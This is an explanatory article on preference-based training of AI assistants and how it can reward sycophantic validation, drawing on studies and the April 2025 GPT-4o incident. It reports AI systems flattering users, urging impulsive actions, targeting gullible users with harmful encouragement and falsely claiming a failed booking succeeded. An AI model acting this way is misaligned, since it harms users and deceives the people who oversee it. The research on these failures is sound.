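# Training AI assistants on what users want or on what is good for them

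## How can a reply that users like fail to be good for them?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that produce text, which companies have trained to answer questions and hold conversations. In part of that training, people choose between two replies to the same message or click a thumbs-up, and the company uses many such choices and ratings to adjust the model so that it produces more of what people liked. This method has done a lot to make assistants pleasant and usable, but it assumes that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes this assumption and disputes it.

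The training target is the measure used to score a model's replies during training, and training pushes the model towards replies that score well on it. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. The question is how far a target based on people's preferences serves their welfare, and what could replace it where it does not.

### How an assistant learns from preferences

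A newly built language model only continues text. Given the opening words of a sentence about the American president in 2006, one such model produced rambling text about governors, senators and a gambling law. Developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers, until it can also answer questions. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage that this section is about. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in detail.

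Training on what users like begins with people comparing two replies and saying which is better. ChatGPT has shown its users pairs of answers side by side, and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had its early raters use an eight-point scale that didn't allow ties. Lambert says in *Lecture 8*, part of a course on the method, that almost everyone trains only on which reply won, discarding how strong the preference was. That record also leaves out why the person chose the reply and what happened afterwards.

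Next, developers train a preference model (much of the literature calls it a reward model) to predict these choices. It takes in a message and a reply and puts out a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. They supposed that each item in a contest has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

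P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If 70 of 100 people prefer A, then exp(−(rA − rB)) must equal 0.3/0.7, so the gap between the scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. During training, developers adjust the preference model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which for a 70–30 split pulls the gap towards 0.85. The probability depends only on this gap, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change it. Two excellent replies can therefore produce the same comparison as two bad ones, and the formula doesn't show whether either reply helped anyone.

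In the last step the assistant writes replies, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) shifts the assistant towards replies that score higher. Because the score only approximates what people want, developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The weight of that penalty, β, determines how closely the assistant's mix of replies reflects disagreement among raters. Suppose A and B were the only possible replies and the starting model gave each half the time. The best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the odds of A by exp(gap/β), where gap is A's score minus B's. At β = 1 the trained assistant gives A 70% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. At β = 0.1 the odds of A are about 4,800 to 1, so the assistant almost never gives the reply that 30 people liked.

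RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and AI systems supply much of the feedback. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert says that one human comparison costs a dollar to ten dollars or more, while an AI judgement costs under a cent. The best-known early scheme, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, had two stages. In the first, a model criticised and rewrote its own replies using written principles, and developers trained it on the rewritten versions. In the second, a model picked whichever of two replies better fitted a principle, and developers used those picks to train the preference model. Developers also use rubrics, which are checklists for a particular request that a judging model marks replies against. Anthropic still calls its constitution, a long statement of how Claude should think and behave, a crucial part of training. Developers still use human preference data too,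 and the leading companies guard theirs as a competitive advantage.

Using written principles to judge replies shifts the difficulty to choosing and interpreting those principles. A principle of choosing the reply the user would prefer leads back to the raters' verdict. If the principle is instead to choose the reply that would serve the user better, someone has to decide what serving a person means.

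### Dana and her sister

This example and its numbers are invented. Dana has written an angry message to her sister and asks an assistant whether it is fair. Reply A says Dana is right. Reply B says how her sister may read the message and asks what Dana wants to happen. Of 100 people in Dana's place, 70 prefer A that day. A month later, 60 of the 100 say B would have served them better.

A preference model trained on the first set of answers scores A 0.85 higher than B. If the other 40 people still prefer A in the second set, a model trained on that set scores B higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At least 30 people must have changed their minds between the two sets, so the assistant would learn opposite habits even though the replies, the people and the formula are the same.

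A may be true in this example, since Dana's message may be perfectly fair. In that case, A is deserved validation (affirming a user's view, feelings or conduct). Validation becomes sycophancy when the facts do not warrant it, and an assistant that has heard only one side of a family quarrel has little basis for knowing whether they do. The verdict a month later is a second opinion from someone who has seen more, but 40 of the 100 do not share it, and it does not settle what was good for anyone.

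The example also assumes a favorable case for preference training, in which the people judging the replies are in Dana's position. Much preference data comes from paid raters, who would be reading about someone else's sister and would never have to face her. Lambert lists as an open question whether paid raters' judgments carry over to the people who use the product.

### Ways for liking and benefit to part

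Dana might like A even though B would do her more good, for at least four reasons. They are worth distinguishing because fixing one can leave the others unfixed.

The user may not know how her sister will react to the message. Anyone who rates a reply as soon as it appears has the same problem, because the sister has not read the message yet. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, an essay from the AI company DeepMind, includes ignorance of the effects among the reasons why people want things that harm them. More information may not solve this problem. The 70 people who chose A could see B's account of the sister's likely reaction when they chose. They had not seen the reaction itself, and a chatbot's forecast is a weak substitute for finding out that the sister has stopped answering the phone.

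Or Dana may believe the forecast and want A anyway, because she is upset now and the falling-out won't come until next week. Gabriel mentions severe hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give far more weight to whatever comes soonest. GoalPref-Bench, a set of test scenarios in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), contains similar conflicts between a user's long-term goal, such as avoiding injury, and a strong immediate preference, such as for extreme workouts. Explaining the risk of injury may achieve little with this user, who may already know about it.

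A series of replies can harm a user even when no single reply is a mistake. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper arguing for assistants optimised for well-being, describes a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. The assistant answers each time that the other person is probably just busy. Any one of those answers may be sensible, and a careful rater could approve it, but over several weeks they let the user put off an honest look at the situation. A method that scores replies one at a time cannot account for that harm.

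People enjoy flattery even when they aren't upset, so a perfectly calm Dana could prefer A just because it tells her she is right. This makes training difficult, because one click has to cover both the pleasure and the advice. An assistant could tell Dana that her anger makes sense without telling her that the message is fair. Anderson and colleagues argue that when ratings reward affirmation, models come to confuse the two and endorse what users do while sympathising with them. Dana's question also invites the assistant to make a moral judgement for her. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Claude, found that users sometimes rated exchanges favourably even when those exchanges risked weakening their own judgement or control.

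The assistant may also have changed what Dana wants. Suppose she has spent a year with an assistant that answers like A. She now finds questions like B's irritating, and her friends, who ask such questions all the time, tiring. She prefers A, gets A and rates it highly. Denton and colleagues worry about this acquired taste for frictionless, one-sided exchanges. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours fitting models to individuals but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives influence what a user wants while the system appears to be serving the user's wishes.

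Ratings cannot detect that an assistant has changed what Dana wants, because she rates it by her changed preferences. Asking her again a month later may not help either, since the assistant will have influenced that answer too. We need an idea of how her preferences would have developed otherwise. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing a person's expected preferences under the current assistant with those expected under a reference assistant at a given time, and limiting how large the difference may become and how fast it may grow. The result depends on the choice of reference, and the paper concedes that the right one varies with culture and the person's stage of development. It also accepts that preferences change naturally. Friends and teachers change what we want too, often for the better, so a shift in Dana's preferences does not prove that the assistant has harmed her. The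 worry is a large or rapid shift caused mainly by the assistant, especially one that leaves her worse off.

### When liking is a good enough guide

Little of this applies when a user asks for a working spreadsheet formula. Anderson and colleagues accept that preference training works well where people can judge success at once, as with code that runs or instructions the assistant has plainly followed. They would keep immediate preference as the target for coding, summarising and retrieving information. Where an answer can be checked, developers may not need preferences at all, because they can base the reward directly on a mathematical result or a passing test. Lambert says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, as with the choice between two short poems about a goldfish.

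Users' approval is a reliable sign that a reply is good for them only if they can tell whether it is good and can see most of what matters about it when they judge it. A checkable fact usually meets both conditions, provided that somebody checks it. Otherwise, a rater may prefer a confident falsehood because it sounds better, without knowing that it is false.

Even code that runs can fail the second condition if the user had hoped to learn programming. The student is pleased with the program but still cannot write one. Denton and colleagues point to a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. Whether a task is among the safe ones therefore depends partly on the user's goal, which may not be clear from the request.

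It would be just as wrong to treat users' approval as a warning sign. Thirty people in the example liked B on the day. Comfort can be what a person needs, and an assistant that took users' displeasure as evidence that its advice was good would be worse than one that flatters them.

### What else an assistant could aim at

If preference at the time of reading is an imperfect target, it helps to compare the alternatives. Gabriel distinguishes six things we might align an AI system with, meaning that we get it to act in accordance with them. They apply to Dana as follows.

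- Instructions: the assistant does what Dana tells it to do. She asked whether the message is fair, so a bare yes or no would meet the request. Gabriel's objection is excessive literalism, with King Midas as the standard warning.
- Expressed intentions: the assistant does what Dana means by her request. She may mean that she wants help in deciding whether to send the thing.
- Revealed preferences: the assistant does what Dana's behaviour suggests she prefers. If she returns more often after replies like A, she gets A.
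- Informed preferences: the assistant does what Dana would want it to do if she were rational and informed.
- Interests, or well-being: the assistant does what is best for Dana, objectively speaking.
- Values: the assistant does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that. The sister's claims now count in their own right, whatever Dana gains or loses.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) remarks that writers on AI often confuse these targets, and the ratings used in training show how easily this happens. Gabriel's revealed preferences come from what people do, while a thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference, which has no separate entry on the list. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes current practice as giving users what their choices or clicks suggest they want, which covers both kinds of preference. It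 cautions that either kind may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (reduced to fit what a person has learned to expect). The two kinds can also conflict; for example, Dana might give A a thumbs-down but come back for more of it every evening.

Gabriel himself leans towards values, partly because principles can combine the other targets and set limits on them. Philosophers usually sort answers to the narrower question of what is good for Dana into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. Hedonism counts only pleasure and pain. Desire theories are the closest to training on preferences. In the simple version, her life goes better to the extent that she gets what she wants. In a more demanding version, what matters is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Objective list theorists hold that certain goods, such as health, knowledge and close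 relationships, make her life go better whether or not she wants them.

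## Do ratings reward validation, and what does training on them do?

Dana's 70–30 split was invented. In real comparisons, people's preference for the validating reply is weaker and varies with the subject and who is judging. Training can still turn a slight preference among raters into a firm habit in the model.

### What people choose when they compare replies

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, an early study of which qualities people prefer in replies, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic used 15,000 pairs of replies from the company's public preference data. Crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply in each pair. GPT-4 compared the replies on 23 features, including truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the workers' choices from those features alone. It predicted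 71.3% of choices correctly on new pairs, almost as many as a large preference model that Anthropic had trained on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply won, though not always the best. Its influence was modest, as no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthful replies also had an advantage.

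This doesn't show how often the user deserved the agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate deserved from undeserved agreement. An AI grader gave each user claim a label such as valid, invalid or contested, and placed each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On a test set of 299 replies, the grader matched the majority verdict of human judges 92% of the time.

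The researchers ran it on three collections of human choices. The first was Anthropic's data again. The second came from Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between replies from different models. The third was Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared four replies at a time. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people chose the more validating reply, minus the share in which they chose the less validating one.

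| | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen reply more validating | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally validating | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen reply less validating | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

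Ties were the most common result everywhere, and much of the lean towards validation came from cases where the user was right. That doesn't fit well with the simple account that people reward flattery and models learn to flatter. The large exception is in the last row. When Chatbot Arena's users made a moral or interpersonal claim that the grader judged invalid, which is the risk with Dana's message, the more validating reply led by 23.4 points. Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less validating reply on the same kind of claim.

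Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users of the site, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers were playing the part of a user. Someone in a real argument may care more about winning it. The figures on stakes are consistent with this. As the user's claim became more consequential, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's data. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) make a related conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the message also judges the replies, because that person shares the mistake in it. The three collections also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so the comparison can't settle the matter.

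People may also choose a sycophantic reply because they can't tell that it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared replies that endorsed them with replies that corrected them. For each misconception, they generated 4,096 endorsements and kept the one that a preference model scored highest, so the endorsements were unusually persuasive. Crowdworkers with no internet access generally preferred a correction that explained the error, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers were judging somebody else's mistake, so they are unlikely to have chosen the endorsements because they felt flattered.

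The preference model used for Claude 2 had similar trouble, scoring the endorsement above an explained correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. It scored the endorsement above a bare correction, which gave no reasons, for 95% of all the misconceptions. The second result may partly reflect a reasonable penalty for curt replies, but it suggests that a true answer needs an explanation to score well against a fluent false one.

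### Asking for truth and rating it

When researchers ask people in advance what they want from AI, truthfulness comes first. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed sets of instructions that 1,500 crowdworkers in 75 countries had written for an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of them, and every other value appeared in less than a quarter. Respondents meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. The answers averaged 40 words, and the researchers treat them as whatever was at the top of people's minds.

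A person can sincerely ask for the truth and then dislike the assistant that tells it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed a four-day week, plastic bans and social media moderation with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to put accuracy first and to disagree respectfully when appropriate. Two had instructions to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly, and the fourth had no special instructions.

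In separate tests, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. Participants still gave the accuracy-first version the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26.

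However, neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary one, which already sided with users' stated views in 72–80% of two-option test questions. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so participants may have objected to how it disagreed rather than to the disagreement itself. Naveed and Fain leave open which it was, but if the tone was the problem, an assistant could regain much of the lost approval by disagreeing more tactfully.

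### Ratings of real conversations

Someone paid to discuss plastic bans has less at stake than someone asking whether to leave a marriage. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined ordinary users' conversations with Claude and the ratings they gave. To protect privacy, an AI system read the conversations and looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential".

- Reality distortion potential: the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In severe cases Claude confirmed that relatives or colleagues were part of a plot against the user.
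- Value judgement distortion potential: the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or acts that ought to express their own values. Some people had Claude write their romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word.

The word "potential" is there because a transcript rarely shows what the user really values or does next. For example, a person who asks Claude to judge a friend may ignore the answer.

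The researchers sampled 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe pattern, reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases of all three kinds together made up around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Sycophantic validation was the most common route to a distorted picture of reality. The distortion was most often about what another person thought or felt, which is what Dana wants to know about her sister.

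To measure approval, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline.

Some conversations showed signs that the harm had actually happened. Among these, approval was again above the baseline where users had come to hold false beliefs, but well below it where they had acted or judged against their own values. Someone who has just adopted a false belief thinks it is true and so has no reason to complain, while someone who has lost a friend over a message they sent does.

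The low ratings are less informative than they look, because the AI system partly selected people who were already unhappy. The signs it searched for often included expressions of regret. The count also leaves out anyone who regretted a message but never went back to tell Claude.

We also don't know whether these users would have liked a more challenging Claude just as much, because they rated whole conversations and nobody rated an alternative reply. Their higher ratings may come from enjoying the attention or the help with wording. The subject of conversation is a less likely explanation, since the pattern held in every domain. It's uncertain, too, which conversations belonged in the group. The AI system's labels fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and a one-level error is enough to move a conversation from "mild" to "moderate"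 and into the group.

The ratings and the comparisons of paired replies together suggest that users don't reward validation on every topic, but often do in personal matters, where a false belief can hurt them most and is hardest for them to check.

### From a slight lean to a strong habit

How far training magnifies a lean depends on β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The earlier sum for Dana's two replies is one case of a general formula for the ideal balance between score and penalty, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give as

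π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the user's message, y is a possible reply, and r is the preference model's score for that reply. The starting model produces the reply with probability π₀, and the ideally trained assistant with probability π. Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one and cancels out when we compare two replies to the same message.

With even starting odds and β = 1, training raises Dana's validating reply, A, to 70% of outputs. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.85/0.2), or about 70, so A makes up about 98.6% of outputs.

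The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave A one time in ten, the same training would raise that to almost nine times in ten. If it never gave A, the probability would stay at zero under the formula. If developers instead used the verdicts from a month later, when 60 of the 100 favoured B, training with the same β of 0.2 would cut A from 50% of outputs to about 12%.

In Anthropic's data, the more validating reply won about 59% of the comparisons in which the two replies differed in how validating they were. By the same calculation, if validation were the only difference between replies, β = 0.2 would turn that 59% into about 85% of outputs. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because real training stops short of the ideal balance and a reply's score depends on much besides validation. Still, a preference that looks harmless in average ratings can become quite noticeable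 in an assistant's replies.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training of this kind makes an assistant agree more often with a user's false belief. If training pushes only weakly toward higher scores, this happens when agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones, among the replies the starting model tends to give. If it pushes strongly, the highest scores matter most, so a few agreeing replies with exceptional scores can increase sycophancy even when corrections score higher on average. The effect is close to zero if the starting model is already confident enough in the facts that it almost always corrects the mistake.

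They then checked how often public preference models score agreement above correction. For each factual question, they added a mistaken suggestion or challenge from the user, generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 correcting ones, and compared the average scores. The agreeing replies had the higher average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Next they tried best-of-N selection, generating N replies and keeping the one with the highest score. With the same preference model, increasing N raised sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored better and lowered it on the others.

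Developers' choice of preference model makes a large difference. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five preference models on multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly, but with a user's suggestion of a wrong answer added. The models switched to the user's answer in 11.7% to 86.9% of cases, depending on the model and the test. One model switched 11.7% of the time on one set of questions and 51% of the time on a set of mathematics problems.

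Research with Anthropic's own preference models provides some of the best evidence against the simple view that optimising for preferred replies makes disempowering ones more common. *Who's in Charge?* used 360 conversations, chosen from 3,600 invented ones as the most likely to draw out a disempowering reply. The researchers generated 32 replies to each and selected among them with a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Stronger selection did not much change the rate of disempowering replies.

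The thumbs-up figures alone would have led one to expect a rise, so a company that assembles its preference data carefully can evidently avoid passing on some of its users' enthusiasm. But the assistant tended to go wrong on these prompts, and the preference model did little to correct it. The AI grader in this test was also inconsistent, sometimes judging the same advice differently because one version added "but you know best".

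Sharma and colleagues also found mixed results in 2023. Best-of-N selection with the Claude 2 preference model made answers less sycophantic in two of their tests, but adding a request for truthful replies to the same preference model reduced sycophancy more. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes about who wrote a poem.

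### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The clearest case from a product in use is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, and it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later.

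OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, the company added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

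OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy. The model generally did well on the company's standard behaviour tests, but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small group of users in A/B tests. These tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use, so they covered both stated and revealed preferences, and the results were favourable. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' approval.

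OpenAI now calls that the wrong decision. The A/B tests were a poor safeguard because OpenAI had trained the model towards replies that earned a thumbs-up, then evaluated it partly by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would easily pass such a test.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback was among the signals it had monitored over the weekend, so users' reactions helped to expose the problem as well as to cause it. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that people simply want as much flattery as they can get. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that behaviour problems can block a launch.

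The episode is suggestive but incomplete evidence about thumbs ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also says the thumbs signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The formula helps explain how a useful signal could do harm here. If one part of the score favours agreement and another counts against it, a small change in their weights can change which of two replies scores higher, and training then magnifies the difference.

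### When only a few users reward bad advice

Six months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried training an assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A second language model played the users and gave the ratings. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developers had already trained to behave safely.

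The assistant soon became unsafe. In one setting, simulated users talked to it as if to a therapist about wanting to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Within a few rounds of training, it was doing so. In another setting, the users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. They tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted to an error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through.

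The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic. Only 2% of the simulated users now rewarded encouragement, and the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The assistant learned to distinguish the two groups by how the conversation described the user, for example as gullible or too reliant on the chatbot. It gave harmful encouragement to the 2% and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

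This follows from the formula, because the score and the ideal mix of replies both depend on x, which includes whatever the user has revealed about themselves. If the assistant can recognise the 2%, the sensible ratings from the other 98% don't protect them. Average approval would not reveal the problem, and standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the model from the 2% experiment and the original model.

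Attempts to prevent the behaviour partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Having a second AI model remove harmful conversations before training stopped the assistant from lying about bookings. But the assistant learned instead to talk people out of the trip, a subtler fault that the second model often missed.

The researchers also let the assistant write out private reasoning before it replied, and in that reasoning it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A developer who replaced ratings with a welfare target would need to look at more than whether the assistant claims to care about people's welfare.

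These results come from a simulation that the researchers designed to contain bad incentives. They show what training on thumbs ratings can produce if some users reward harmful advice, but the experiment did not measure how many real users do. The researchers argue that a very small number would be enough. Companies also mix thumbs ratings with other signals, as OpenAI did, so the experiment is closer to a worst case than to common practice.

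### How much of the habit comes from ratings

Preference training may not be where most sycophancy begins. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy from every stage of training. They measured how often each copy gave up a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, or validated and indulged the user when giving personal advice.

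Before preference training began, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. They were sycophantic when newly built, and training on examples of good answers made them more so on opinions and personal advice. One model's sycophancy score on personal advice rose from 41% to 77% after training on examples, then slipped to 74% after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

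That is a serious objection to blaming ratings for everything. It applies less to cases like GPT-4o's, because these three models learned from fixed collections of comparisons rather than from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by people using a product. The personal advice test also counts some validation that the user may deserve.

OpenAI says that people or existing models write the example answers it uses. If an existing model has picked up a habit of validation from its own raters, its answers could pass that habit to a new model before anyone collects new ratings. Yang and colleagues' results can't show whether the habit comes from those earlier ratings or whether the example answers would have taught it anyway. Either way, a developer who fixed only the preference data would leave much of the sycophancy in place.

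AI judges can also introduce undeserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a judging model turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into marking criteria, then trained a small model on the marks. This raised undeserved agreement by about three percentage points compared with training on criteria that played those values down. The researchers had picked values they expected to have this effect, and values chosen at random sometimes raised undeserved agreement and sometimes lowered it.

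Some of the pressure toward validation arises without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, undeserved agreement rose by an average of seven points across 14 already trained models. An assistant with stored information about Dana may therefore side with her more readily than one that has no information about her, even if both were trained on the same ratings.

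## Are people who are validated worse off afterwards?

Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked disempowering them, but those ratings don't show how the users fared later. Experiments can test this better by randomly assigning people to a validating assistant or a comparison group, asking everyone how they liked it, and then measuring an effect outside the chat, such as whether they still want to apologise to a friend. The results depend on whether the comparison group gets an assistant that disapproves of the user, one that stays neutral, or no assistant at all.

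### After a quarrel

The experiments closest to Dana's situation are by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first put 11,587 queries to 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and counted how often the replies explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

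That figure combines three sets of queries. On general requests for advice, the gap between models and people was 48%. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was zero, while the models endorsed the writer in 51% of cases. For statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models' endorsement rate was 47%. The three numbers average about 49. Because a percentage increase over zero is undefined, the headline figure should probably be read as a gap in percentage points.

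Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the author of one of four Reddit posts, read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done, and wrote a message to the other person involved. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a live model for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of getting the validating version, in points on seven-point scales.

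| | Imagined dilemma, tone also varied | Imagined dilemma, supposed author also varied | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
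| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People liked the validating replies more and came away surer of themselves and less willing to make amends. The effects on conviction and willingness to make amends were smallest where the quarrel was real, presumably because people have already partly made up their minds about their own quarrels. Willingness to make amends is only an intention, stated minutes after the conversation. In their messages to the other person, which are a little closer to behaviour, half of the participants apologised or admitted fault after validation, compared with three-quarters after disapproval.

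A warm, human tone made no significant difference to conviction or willingness to repair. It also didn't raise the rated quality of the replies, which is evidence against the idea that an assistant could disagree with users and keep their approval just by sounding friendlier. People trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced them just as much. One likely reason for the effect is that the validating replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

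The main weakness is that validation was compared with disapproval, so the difference could arise because validation hardened people or because disapproval softened them. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault. Some of the 800 participants were presumably in the right, and a stronger wish to apologise isn't obviously an improvement for them.

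*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that did use a neutral assistant, in which 1,099 people discussed conflicts. After one conversation, those with a validating assistant blamed the other person no more than those with a neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. The two results can both be right, because blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise. But together they suggest that disapproval accounts for a fair part of the gap in the table. Dana's reply B, which asks what she wants to happen and how her sister may feel, is closer to the neutral assistant than to the disapproving one, so giving her B may help less than the table implies.

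### Three weeks of advice

Dana would probably consult her assistant more than once, and one of Ibrahim and colleagues' five main studies lasted three weeks. The five studies included 3,075 people in total, and all the assistants ran on GPT-4o. The researchers told the validating assistant to agree with and support the user's views. For the neutral assistant, a second pass removed any affirming language the model had produced by default.

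In the first part of the study, 228 people said how important various kinds of support would be when seeking advice on a personal matter, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They wanted understanding and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI, while practical information mattered about equally from either.

Next, 391 people discussed a situation of their own with either the validating or the neutral assistant. They rated the validating one higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for making them feel capable and valued (d = 0.73), but no higher for information. Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. So the validating assistant provided what people had said they look for in friends and family.

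The researchers then asked whether this changes how people approach those friends and family. After a similar conversation, 592 people imagined raising the same matter with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had talked to the validating assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26).

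In the three-week study, the researchers assigned 1,364 people to the validating assistant, the neutral one, a challenging one that pointed out flaws in their reasoning, or no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics on which validation could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

Participants felt more understood by the validating assistant than by the neutral one, found it more helpful and felt better after talking to it. Those who used the validating assistant were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). The time they spent with other people did not change. The validating assistant also narrowed the gap with friends and family as a source of advice by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

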